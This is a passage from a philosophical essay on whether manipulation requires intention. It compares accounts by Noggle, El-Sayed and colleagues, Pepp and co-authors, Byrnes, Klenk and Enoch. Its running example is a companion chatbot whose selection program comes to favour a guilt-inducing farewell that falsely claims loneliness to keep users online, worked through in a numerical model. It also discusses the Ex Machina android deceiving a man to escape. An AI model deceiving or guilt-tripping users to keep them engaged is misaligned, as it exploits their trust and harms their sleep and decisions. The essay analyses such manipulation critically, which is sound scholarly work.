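Definitions based on damaged reasoning have trouble with pressure, since a teenager who nags for a new phone may not trick anyone. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, explains both trickery and pressure with his Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. In pressure, it is an *akratic* choice, one the person makes against her own better judgement. A father who thinks his son shouldn't have the phone, but buys it to get some quiet, makes an akratic choice.

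The farewell could manipulate the user in either way. If the message makes her feel that she would be abandoning someone, she adopts a misplaced emotion and acts on it. If she knows that the chatbot feels nothing and that she ought to be asleep, but can't bring herself to close the app after its plea, she acts akratically. In both cases the message works because she makes a mistake. But another user might read the same words, feel little, and decide that ten more minutes would be pleasant. Because she has made no mistake, the message hasn't manipulated her on this account.

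Unlike his 1996 definition, Noggle's 2025 formula doesn't require an aim. The influence must operate by introducing a mistake, and a message can do that whoever or whatever selected it. In an intermediate version of the theory, however, Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and only something with an aim can attempt anything. The description of the 2025 book is also about people with aims, since it refers to the levers that manipulators use "to get us to do what they want". The Mistake Account can be applied to the farewell program without changing the account's wording, but Noggle might not agree with doing so.

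The account's treatment of pressure is also open to question. The father might reasonably judge that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. He would then be making no mistake, but his son's nagging would still look manipulative. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle allows that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people. Noggle and Cohen have since debated their theories in the Journal of Practical Ethics. In *Reflections on Cohen on Manipulation* (2026), Noggle agrees with much of what Cohen says, though their accounts are quite different. The debate's editors, De Marco and Davies, plan to publish commentaries by four other authors in March 2027.

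### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

People who test AI systems have a practical reason to leave intention out: it is easier to read what a model has written than to establish what, if anything, it was trying to do. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, quote Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The paper's own definition omits both adverbs, although Susser is a co-author. Under this definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making.

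The farewell meets each condition. The program's records show that the farewell tends to change what users do. It misrepresents the chatbot as capable of loneliness, and users who act on that basis make worse decisions than they otherwise would.

El-Sayed and colleagues then distinguish *process harm* from *outcome harm*. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or thinking. Outcome harm is the harm that follows from what the person comes to believe or do. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to, when no one knows about the allergy.

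They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from one user to another. Encouragement to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already too thin, and a developer can't tell from the text which effect it will have. The company might also justify its message by arguing that lonely users are better off staying. That would answer a charge of outcome harm but not one of process harm, because the message would still have worked by misleading them.

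To decide what developers should fix first, El-Sayed and colleagues sort persuasive techniques into six groups, which they call mechanisms, and rank them by how likely they are to cause process harm. The farewell uses four of the six:

| Mechanism | Risk of process harm | Use in the farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | The chatbot implies that it will be lonely |
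| Manipulative strategies | Higher | An appeal to guilt |
| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | The word "I" and simulated feelings |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Talk of depending on the user |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | None |
| Personalisation | Lower | None, since the program sends messages out at random |

They present the ranking as a rough way to set priorities. It also relies on what they call a widespread consensus that manipulation does harm through its process. Cohen rejects this because he thinks much manipulation is harmless. In places, they also still describe manipulation in terms of aims. They write that manipulative strategies are dangerous because their "primary objective" is to bypass rational decision-making, but a guilt appeal that a program found by trial and error has no such objective.

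In 2024 this was largely a plan for research. El-Sayed and colleagues proposed testing models for each mechanism and training other models to detect it. In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues took a similar approach to real products in their study of companion apps. If their definition of manipulation had required an aim, they could not have counted anything until they had investigated each company.

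### The streak of mud and the stranger at dinner

The main objection to influence accounts is that they count too many things as manipulation. In their chapter "Manipulative Machines", Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson describe Jane, who is afraid of cracks in the pavement. She sees a streak of mud and mistakes it for a crack, which gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, neither of which is in her interest. The mud has subverted her reasoning about where to walk by introducing a mistake, yet nobody would say that it had manipulated her.

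Their other case is Daniel, whose sudden desire to get drunk seemed to count against influence accounts in the discussion of aims. As Pepp and her co-authors describe him for Cardiff University, he has been sober for three months and recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and the desire returns. The stranger is only eating dinner, but by Barnhill's definition has influenced Daniel's desires directly, for the worse and against his interests. By Wood's definition, the sight of the stranger has circumvented his rational decision-making. If Daniel orders a drink against his better judgement, he has also made the kind of mistake that Noggle describes.

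Someone could accept the result and say that Jane and Daniel were manipulated. Wood's view suggests this reply, since he already counts influence by circumstances as manipulation. On this reply, the verdict sounds odd only because most manipulation has a manipulator, so we look for one. For Daniel, the evening is much the same as it would have been if an enemy had hired the stranger to sit there. His friends would have equally good reason to move him to another table either way.

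The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less useful. Optical illusions would count as manipulation, and so would a bakery smell that tempts someone off a diet. "Manipulated" would mean little more than "led into a mistake", which we can already say. It also removes a distinction that matters in practice. A user who learns that a message is manipulative can expect more like it and can demand that somebody change it, but Jane has no reason to expect the next streak of mud to be any better at frightening her than the last one.

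Another answer to the objection considers what an influence tends to do, not just what it did once. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does this with the word "likely", and it covers only outputs that a system communicates to users, so it excludes both cases. But considering tendencies alone works better for Daniel's case than for Jane's. A stranger's face doesn't generally make people want to drink, but crack-like streaks of mud may frighten Jane every time. And restricting the definition to messages seems arbitrary unless something about messages explains the restriction. The definition still lacks a connection between the effect and the reason the influence occurs, which the selection condition requires. The guilt-inducing farewells keep appearing because they keep users online, whereas frightening Jane isn't why the mud is on the pavement.

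The two cases therefore count against the claim that a bad effect on reasoning is sufficient for manipulation. They leave open whether such an effect is necessary, and they don't support the view that manipulation also requires an aim.

### Whether guidance and manipulation really differ

A more radical doubt is that there may be no principled difference between manipulating people and helping them think. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, raises it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He wants to build systems that advise people without manipulating them, so he needs a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a machine's motivation. Such a definition is hard to find because people's goals are unsettled, and a brainwasher, a wise friend and a plain statement of fact can all change them.

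Byrnes thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. On this picture, a person's choices begin with a will that has no causes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of hers. But everyone's desires have causes, including biology and surroundings. Byrnes concludes that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to say that it is or isn't manipulating them. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. If he is right, his argument also counts against aim accounts, since an aim seems necessary partly because we feel that a manipulated choice really belongs to someone else's will.

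Byrnes considers several ways to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence and finds none that would serve his purpose. A system could leave people wanting what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but then it couldn't tell them anything important. It could be indifferent to what they end up wanting, but he thinks such a system would explain things badly, since a good teacher has to care whether the student understands. Or it could learn from people's own judgements about which influences are good, but its influence might gradually change those judgements.

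The best answer is that the distinction doesn't need an uncaused will. Every thermometer reading has a cause, but some readings are accurate and others are wrong because someone is holding a match to the bulb. Decisions can likewise be caused and still differ in how well they respond to the facts. Suppose a sleep tracker tells the user that she has averaged five hours a night this week, and she goes to bed. If she had been sleeping well, a working tracker would have told her so. The chatbot's plea would be the same whether or not anyone was going to be lonely. Both messages change what she does, but only the tracker's makes her decision depend on a relevant fact.

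This also explains why wanting to change someone's mind isn't itself the problem. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* gives the example of a politician who influences people to vote for him, which is in a way the point of democracy. What matters is how he does it. According to the article, if we treated all influence as equally suspect, we would have no way to choose between influence that empowers people and influence that harms them.

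The line is still unclear in some cases. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new and work mainly by frightening them, but the fear fits the danger. Cohen, who treats manipulation as a matter of degree, thinks there is no clear boundary. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, draw a boundary but also measure degrees of manipulation with a "hypothetical disclosure test". A simple test of this kind is to imagine telling the target how the influence works. If the user learned that a program had kept the plea because it delayed other people's bedtimes, the plea would probably become much less persuasive. Learning how the tracker counts hours would probably not make its advice any less persuasive.

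Byrnes himself mentions a standard that would separate the two messages. An influence is counsel if it moves someone towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulation if it moves her away from that. He has some concerns about this standard, but his main one is that he doesn't know how to train a system to care about it. That is a serious problem for someone designing an AI system, but it is no reason to think that the chatbot's plea and the tracker's report are the same kind of influence.

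His doubt has more force when an influence changes what a person cares about. The user in the farewell case wanted to be asleep by eleven, and by that standard the message led her into a mistake. Suppose that after a year of such evenings she no longer minds being tired, and prefers the chatbot's company to anything she might do the next day. Her late nights now fit her goals, so comparing her conduct with those goals shows no mistake. Defenders of an influence account would have to show that something went wrong in how she acquired those goals. To do that, they would need to specify what she should have cared about, or how she would have chosen if she had reflected before the year began.

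## The view that manipulation is influence kept because it works

An influence account must exclude the streak of mud and the stranger at dinner without again requiring an aim. In their article for Cardiff University, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson keep the idea that manipulative behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. They propose adding a selection condition, which requires this tendency to be part of the reason the behaviour occurs. The stranger doesn't meet it, because his effect on Daniel has nothing to do with why he looks as he does. If an enemy had hired him for his resemblance to Daniel's former partner, his presence at the restaurant would meet it.

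Their main example is an imaginary algorithm at Instagram. An engineer designs it to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows far-right videos calling for insurrection, alongside gun advertisements, to Americans of every political leaning. Some viewers sympathise with the videos. Others find them repulsive but can't look away, and a few may buy a gun out of fear. The engineer didn't expect any of this. But the algorithm shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, so it meets the condition. Pepp and her co-authors conclude that the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

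The algorithm shows the far-right videos because they hold attention, and they hold the frightened viewers' attention by bypassing their judgement. If the videos stopped doing that, these viewers would stop watching, and the algorithm would recommend something else. One might object that the algorithm selects only for attention, since it would have recommended cookery videos if people had watched those for longer. But the condition requires only that the bad influence be part of the explanation for why the algorithm shows the videos.

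The selection condition can't define manipulation by itself, because people also keep honest methods that work. A teacher might try three explanations of long division and then use only the one her pupils understood. She keeps it because of its effect on them, but nobody would call her manipulative, since it works by helping them understand the method. The condition therefore needs an influence account to identify the bad ways of influencing people, and it inherits that account's difficulties. If we aren't sure whether a charity's letter makes readers feel guiltier than they should, learning that the charity keeps sending it because it raises money won't settle the question.

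### A guilt-inducing farewell in numbers

A simplified version of the farewell program shows how a message can become common because of its effect. Suppose the program has only two wordings. A plain farewell keeps 5% of users in the conversation, and a guilt-inducing one keeps 9%. At first, the program sends the guilt-inducing message to 1% of users and the plain one to everyone else. After each round, it uses each wording in proportion to the number of users that wording kept. If *p* is the guilt-inducing message's share in one round, its share in the next round, *p′*, is:

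*p′* = 0.09*p* / (0.09*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

Of the 10,000 users in the first round, 100 receive the guilt-inducing message and 9 of them stay. The other 9,900 receive the plain message and 495 of them stay. Of the 504 users who stay, 9 received the guilt-inducing message, so its share in the next round is about 1.8%.

| Rounds completed | Share of guilt-inducing messages | Users who stay, overall |
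|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 16% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 53% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 78% | 8.1% |
| 15 | 99% | 8.9% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of guilt-inducing to plain messages by 9/5, or 1.8. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches about 3.6 to 1 after ten rounds, when guilt-inducing messages make up 78% of the total. If both messages had kept 5% of users, the guilt-inducing share would have stayed at 1%, so the guilt-inducing message's effect on users explains nearly all of the 78%.

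A copywriter doing the program's job would have noticed that appeals to guilt kept more people and chosen to send more of them. Her intention would have come in at that choice. In the program, the formula replaces the choice. It uses only the two success rates and the current share, so it would give the same answer if the 9% had stayed because the message was funny. No other step requires anyone to want users to feel guilty, since the first guilt-inducing message can be a random variant and the program counts only who stays.

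Some companies already use A/B testing software that works in a similar way. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites Harry Brignull's account of tools that run the test and then adopt the winning version automatically. Someone who switches on this feature may only want more sales, and may never notice that the winning version tricks customers or wears them down.

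### Manipulative signals in biology

Biologists use an equation of the same form to calculate how quickly a gene spreads. Some have long described animal signals as manipulative without suggesting that the animals intend anything. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs defined communication as behaviour that selection appears to have shaped to influence another animal's senses, so that the other animal acts to the sender's advantage. Billings and Blumstein (2019) explain in *Communication* that, under this definition, senders communicate by manipulating receivers. Biologists distinguish signals from *cues*, which influence animals without having evolved to do so. An owl can find a mouse by watching the grass move, but the grass moves only because the mouse is looking for food. The stranger's face is also a cue for Daniel.

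Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception along similar lines. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of another kind of firefly and eat the males that approach. The females surely have no intentions about what the males will believe, but Artiga and Paternotte count the flashes as deceptive because they misinform the males and have the function of doing so. On their view, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. This distinguishes deception from honest mistakes. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms the others, but that isn't the call's function, because monkeys make these calls only because the calls have been right often enough.

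Artiga and Paternotte want one account of deception that covers both fireflies and people, so they allow an intention to give something its function. A screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody ever uses it, and a lie is for misleading people even if the liar tells it only once. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the idea to people who don't intend to deceive. If the function of someone's behaviour was to mislead, the other person was not misled by accident.

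Other philosophers objected that "misinform" was unclear. If it means causing a false belief, nothing can deceive an insect that has no beliefs. If it means making something untrue seem more probable, the definition covers too much. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, so a bird that sees a monarch has more reason to think it may be seeing a viceroy. But both taste unpleasant, and a bird that avoids both hasn't been deceived. In reply, Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, say that a deceptive trait has the function of making the receiver misrepresent something, and does this by partly copying something else. The chatbot's plea fits this description well because it copies what a lonely friend might say and gives the user the same impression that someone will miss her.

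Dawkins and Krebs's original definition was criticised for a different reason: it treated the receiver as passive. Receivers evolve too, and selection favours those that ignore signals that harm them. In 1984, Krebs and Dawkins revised their account to say that senders try to manipulate receivers while receivers try to read senders' minds. A later definition by John Maynard Smith and David Harper requires the receiver's response to have evolved as well. Biologists still haven't fully settled whether to think of communication as passing on information or as manipulation, according to Beecher's *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (2021).

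The criticism also applies to the farewell example, which assumes that users never change. If they learned to ignore pleas from chatbots, the 9% would fall, and the message would spread more slowly or disappear. But the company's program can learn from thousands of goodbyes a day, while each user learns mainly from her own. Also, under the 1978 definition, a signal is manipulative if the sender gains, even if the receiver gains too, so the definition can't replace an account of which influences are bad.

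### Klenk's indifference account

Klenk also replaces intention with function. He developed his account partly to cover manipulation that nobody hides. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows Anne Barnhill's example of a father who gets his daughter to cancel a trip by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. On Klenk's account, an influence is manipulative if it is aimed at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to show the target what reasons she has. The manipulator wants a method that works and is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) interprets "aimed at" in terms of function, so that machines can meet the definition. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, not to show them why a video is worth their time. Likewise, the farewell program's function is to keep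 users online, not to give them good reasons to stay.

Klenk's account and the selection condition can give different verdicts on an honest message. Suppose the program generates one reminding the user that she wanted to practise for tomorrow's job interview. She had forgotten, and she stays for a good reason. If this message keeps 9% of users, it spreads as fast as the guilt-inducing one. The selection condition, joined to an influence account, doesn't count it as manipulative, because it helps her decide well. Klenk's account seems to count it as manipulative, since the program kept it only because it worked. Klenk accepts a similar verdict on Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Calling the politician manipulative is a fair criticism of her, but the voters she persuades have much less to complain about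 than the user who stays out of misplaced guilt.

Klenk sees a risk that his account will make all generative AI manipulative, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. As a first idea for detecting indifference, he suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. This test would bring the two views closer together. A program designed to help users decide might well have sent the interview reminder, but it wouldn't have sent the guilt-inducing plea.

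### What the concept is for

Pepp and her co-authors defend the selection condition partly on practical grounds. They want a concept of manipulation that helps us decide where to place responsibility for algorithms that seem manipulative and how to prevent some of the harm. If manipulation required an intention, investigators of the Instagram algorithm would look for an engineer who meant to manipulate users and find none. Under the co-authors' concept, they would instead examine the algorithm and whether the company took enough care before releasing it. In another article for Cardiff University, Klenk adds that there are too many individual influences to judge each separately, so regulators need general categories.

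The selection condition is useful for prevention because it identifies influences that are likely to recur. Deleting the guilt-inducing message won't help for long if the program then favours another message that works in the same way. Changing what the program counts could help much more. Suppose it counted only users who said the next day that they were glad they had stayed, and that these were 4% of users who got the plain message and 2% of those who got the guilt-inducing one. The ratio of guilt-inducing to plain messages would then halve every round, so without any change in anyone's motives, the guilt-inducing message's share would fall from 78% to less than 0.4% in ten rounds.

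Under this condition, investigators also don't have to judge anyone's state of mind. Klenk points out that the words of a message often don't settle whether it is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and we can't tell which without knowing the speaker's motives or how the message came about. An investigator could learn how the farewell program's messages came about from the company's records of what it tried and what happened. She would have no such records for Joan, who may not even know why she gives her relatives such lavish presents.

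But outsiders rarely have access to a company's records. Under the selection condition, De Freitas and colleagues would have had to find out why companion apps send guilt appeals before calling the appeals manipulative. For outside testers, the condition therefore has the same drawback as an aim requirement.

### Side effects

Some harmful influences spread without contributing to their own success. Suppose the first guilt-inducing message also claims that adults need only five hours' sleep. The claim doesn't affect whether users stay, but it spreads because it is attached to a plea that does affect this. A user believes the claim and starts setting her alarm earlier. The program has given her a harmful false belief, but the belief is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart, and doesn't explain why the program keeps the message. The selection condition implies that the message manipulates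 her into staying but only misinforms her about sleep.

This distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the program, though she may not care about it, since she is tired either way. The company can delete the claim about sleep without losing any users, and nothing in the program will favour bringing it back. If the company deletes the plea, it will lose users, and the program will favour any new plea that keeps them. So it is reasonable to use separate words for the two effects, as long as nobody assumes that the side effect is less harmful.

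The distinction also depends on what the program measures. If it chose messages by how much people used the app over a month, and tired users turned to it more often, the claim about sleep would help to keep the message in use. The claim would then count as manipulative, although its effect on the user hadn't changed. A defender of the selection condition has to accept this result. That is easier if we are asking how to stop the influence, which does depend on what the program measures, than if we are asking what happened to the user.

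### The first user

The first users to receive the guilt-inducing plea are a harder case for the selection condition. The plea was then only a random variant, with no results in its favour. One of these users felt the same guilt and lost the same half hour as someone who received the message ten rounds later, but under the selection condition only the later user was manipulated. So the condition, like an aim account, can distinguish between two users whose experience was the same, even when the same program sent both messages.

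Artiga and Paternotte accept a similar result in biology. They imagine a mutation that suddenly causes part of a population to misuse an existing signal. At first, they say, this is more like a collective error than deception, because the mutation didn't spread because of its effect. But they don't require a long history. A trait can have a function because of what has recently kept it in existence, even if it is unstable.

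The difference between the first user and later ones seems to be partly a matter of degree. After one round, the message's share has risen only from 1% to 1.8%, so more than half of the people who receive it would have received it anyway. After ten rounds, only about one recipient in 78 would have. A defender could say that the message becomes more manipulative as its effect explains more of its use. Or she could say that the company's continuing practice of sending the message is manipulative, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a single sending is. This second reply suits the aim of preventing repeated harm, but it doesn't help the first user, who would have to describe her complaint differently, perhaps by saying that the chatbot misled her.

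This problem mostly doesn't arise with people, because a person's intention can make an influence manipulative even if it has no history of working. Iago's first deception of Othello already counts, because he arranges the evidence to lead Othello to a particular conclusion. Real chatbots may also have a relevant history before they send their first farewell, if their training has already favoured similar pleas.

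### Changing the subject

A critic could agree that the selection condition describes something worth preventing but deny that it describes manipulation. Most philosophers who work on manipulation hold some form of aim account, as Pepp and her co-authors acknowledge. The critic would say that dropping the aim changes what the word means, just as "promise" would change its meaning if a barometer could break one. The biological precedent doesn't answer this objection. Biologists may be using "manipulation" as a convenient metaphor, and they use it to explain how signals evolve, not to blame the animals that send them.

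How serious the charge is depends on what a definition should do. Klenk distinguishes two standards. On the narrow standard, a good definition covers all and only the cases of manipulation. On the broad standard, it also matters whether using the definition has good practical and moral results. He leaves open how far the second standard should outweigh the first. He thinks popular opinion can't decide everything. For example, if a chatbot persuaded its users that covert influence was legitimate, designers shouldn't revise their theory of manipulation to agree.

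The selection condition can partly meet even the narrow standard, because it also covers the clearest cases, such as the copywriter who sends guilt-inducing messages because they make people stay. Some cases without a schemer also seem to fit the ordinary word. Suppose someone who sincerely fears bad luck adds a warning to a chain letter that anyone who breaks the chain will fall ill. Frightened readers copy this version more often than the others, and after a few years it is the only one left. Everyone who passes it on believes the warning, but many people would call the letter manipulative without wanting to accuse anyone who sent it. This is only one example, but it suggests that the new definition extends a way people already use the word. Research on what people ordinarily mean by manipulation had barely begun when Klenk surveyed the subject in 2024.

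The broad standard also risks implying blame where there is none. Klenk mentions that calling some AI products manipulative might be desirable because it would expose them to public scrutiny or regulation. But the word attracts scrutiny largely because people hear it as an accusation. If a regulator called the farewell program manipulative in the new sense, the public might conclude that someone at the company had schemed against its users, and the engineers could fairly object that nobody had.

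## The view that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice

The first user to receive the guilt-inducing farewell has a complaint that the selection condition can't explain. Michael Klenk's 2022 chapter offers an account that treats her like every later user. Unlike his indifference account, which starts from the influencer, it starts from the person influenced. In one of his examples, the film *Ex Machina*, an android called Ava pretends to love a software engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk thinks we can say what happened to Caleb without settling whether Ava has intentions.

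According to Klenk, behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. "Behaviour" here includes beliefs, desires and emotions as well as actions. An injustice is a violation of someone's rights or entitlements, and it can be slight. The word "because" means that the injustice makes the behaviour manipulated and does not merely correlate with it.

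Suppose users are entitled not to have a company's product invent a lonely friend to stop them leaving. The farewell then violates that entitlement, which explains the lost half hour. The first user and the ten-thousandth were both manipulated, and so was anyone who read the same words from a copywriter. But this verdict depends on whether users have that entitlement, which Klenk's definition can't determine.

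### Othello, a machine and a bad dream

For Klenk, the injustice in *Othello* is Iago's disregard for Othello's reasons. Iago chose what to say for its effect and didn't care whether it showed Othello the truth. This violated a duty to Othello and explains why Othello believed Desdemona was unfaithful and went on to kill her.

Klenk then supposes that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he came to hold it, so the belief's history is what matters. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg like Ava, the same thing would be wrong with Othello's belief. But if Iago had been honest and Othello had formed the belief because of a bad dream or the onset of insanity, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. Klenk concludes that manipulated behaviour requires an injustice.

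The dream version, however, removes the schemer and his carefully chosen words as well as the injustice, so an aim account and the selection condition give the same verdict. The cyborg version doesn't clearly count against an aim account either, because we can easily imagine that a cyborg that plots as Iago does has aims. A better test would be a speech program that produced Iago's sentences through an unforeseeable fault. It is harder to see why Othello would suffer an injustice in that case if he suffers none when he dreams the same sentences.

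Critics have also looked for cases of manipulation without injustice, such as flirting or sulking to get a partner's attention. Klenk replies that an injustice can be trivial, and that the manipulation may be permissible all things considered. Nathan Wildman suggested a harder case, in which Iago and Othello play chess. Iago makes moves to convince Othello that he will attack on the queen's side, then attacks on the king's side and wins. Klenk says that Othello was perhaps fooled but not manipulated, since no norm of chess requires players to care about revealing their reasons. These replies are consistent, but together they make the definition hard to test, because Klenk expects to find some injustice, however small, in any case that seems to be manipulation, and denies that a case is manipulation when it clearly involves no injustice.

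### Preferences formed under oppression

Klenk takes the central idea from David Enoch's work on *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their other options are closed. Aesop's fox, for example, decides he doesn't want the grapes because he can't reach them. Some of these preferences are harmless, as when a music lover learns she will never be a great composer and comes to prefer philosophy. Others are disturbing. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who wholeheartedly approves of doing so.

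Many philosophers think that her preference is not fully autonomous, meaning roughly that in acting on it she isn't the author of her own life, but it is hard to say why. Her desires don't conflict, and if she approves of them completely, that may only show how deep the oppression is. The content of the preference can't be the problem either, since another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that expected nothing of the kind. Enoch therefore looks at the preference's history, and proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violate the person's rights shaped it "in the appropriate way". It is even less autonomous if the injustice is more serious or played a larger part.

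Klenk extends this from preferences to mental states in general, and from a lack of autonomy to manipulation. One of his examples, from Martha Nussbaum, is Vasanti, who thought of abuse as a normal part of a woman's life after years in an abusive marriage. Klenk says that women like her seem manipulated. Enoch is more doubtful, saying it isn't clear in what sense deeply oppressed people are necessarily coerced or manipulated.

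The extension also loses some of the support that Enoch's view has. Enoch relies on the intuition that the hungry woman is not the author of her life. Klenk denies that manipulated people must lack autonomy, and *Autonomy and online manipulation* also defends this position. If someone can be manipulated and fully autonomous, an intuition that Vasanti lacks autonomy is weak evidence that she was manipulated. Klenk needs a separate intuition about manipulation, and fewer people are likely to share it.

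### The hostage who learns the piano

An injustice can cause a preference without making it suspect. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing, and still does after his release. The kidnapping was a serious injustice and helped to cause the preference, but the preference seems to be fully his own.

Enoch's explanation is that the pianist's preference isn't sensitive to the injustice of the situation. It mattered that the pianist was shut in with a piano, but not that anyone had wronged him by doing so. Enoch admits that this is imprecise and relies partly on our ability to recognise a deviant causal chain when we see one. Klenk's explanation is that the same desire would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice, for example if snow had trapped the pianist in a hut for the winter.

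Klenk's test is hard to reconcile with his main example. Suppose Iago had honestly misunderstood the handkerchief and, out of concern, had told Othello everything he says in the play. There would have been no injustice, and Othello would have believed the same thing. By the test Klenk applies to the pianist, the injustice doesn't explain Othello's belief either. Klenk could reply that an honest Iago makes the circumstances too different, but a winter in a hut also differs from a kidnapping, and he doesn't say which differences count.

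Enoch's requirement has the opposite problem when applied to manipulation. If an employer withholds a worker's wages and she becomes furious, her anger is highly sensitive to the injustice, but it would be odd to say she was manipulated into it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man who likes to solve his problems alone. He can't overcome his society's homophobia that way, so he reluctantly joins an activist group, and working with others gradually becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Oppression led directly to his new preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call choices based on it nonautonomous. It would be at least as strange to call them manipulated.

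In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew suggests that whether consent is effective depends on how an injustice shaped the preference behind it. Holt never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Caring for the child makes Holt pay attention to what raising a child is like, and Holt comes to value it. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective. He contrasts Holt, who had room to make up their own mind, with a patient who had little access to other ways of thinking. She agrees to dangerous surgery because everything in her society has taught her that a life without work is worthless.

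This is a promising way to explain "relevant". The pianist and the activist also had room to discover what they valued, while Vasanti may have had very little. But Pettigrew is writing about consent, and borrowing his answer would change Klenk's view. Klenk holds that what matters is the injustice behind a mental process, and that no type of process is at fault in itself. If the mechanism determines which injustices count, his view becomes partly an influence account, with an added requirement of injustice.

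### What disagreement about manipulation shows

Klenk also argues from the fact that people disagree about what manipulation is. In an unpublished 2021 experiment, he, Xun Liu and Hancock gave participants short descriptions of clear cases, including Othello's, and asked them to rate whether the victims had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Participants regarded the cases as manipulation but disagreed significantly about the condition underlying it, much as philosophers do.

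Klenk proposes that people who name different conditions as the one underlying all manipulated behaviour are all responding to injustice, which he thinks is present in every case. If the single condition were something else, such as deception, everyone who named a different one would be mistaken. Klenk thinks that so much error would be surprising, because humans evolved to detect cheats and manipulation is a way of cheating people.

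The proposal doesn't remove the error, though. If injustice is what makes Othello's behaviour manipulated, a participant who says deception does is still wrong, even if she is responding to injustice without realising it. Klenk's rivals can also say that people respond to something they don't name. Noggle could say they respond to the mistake Iago induces, and an aim theorist could say they respond to Iago's plan. The experiment can't decide between these three explanations, because injustice wasn't among the four options and a case like Othello's contains an injustice, a mistake and a plan.

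The point about evolution is also weaker than it looks, because people who are good at spotting manipulation needn't be good at saying what all cases of it have in common. Klenk considers an objection of this kind and replies that we would then have no explanation of why people apply the word competently, and that evolution would have favoured getting the condition right because different conditions have different practical implications. But competence doesn't require an ability to state the rule, since native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks.

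Klenk also assumes that there is only one condition, which Cohen denies. Klenk defends the assumption on grounds of simplicity, and adds that we couldn't learn what manipulation requires from a list of sufficient conditions. But a simpler theory is preferable only if it fits the cases as well as its rivals do. A more informative experiment would include cases with injustice or a scheme but not both. If people said that years of unjust treatment had manipulated Vasanti but that the chess player hadn't manipulated his opponent, Klenk's view would gain real support.

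### How technology could supply the injustice

On this account, a machine can manipulate people without having intentions, but there must be an injustice. Klenk uses Miranda Fricker's idea of *epistemic injustice*, which wrongs people in their capacity as knowers, to argue that injustices can occur without anyone directly committing them. One form is testimonial injustice, in which listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their experiences. In the early 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her had no familiar term such as "sexual harassment" for what he was doing. The boss wronged her, but no particular person deprived her of the concept. If she decided that she was being oversensitive and said nothing, the missing concept would help explain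 her silence, which could then count as manipulated on Klenk's account.

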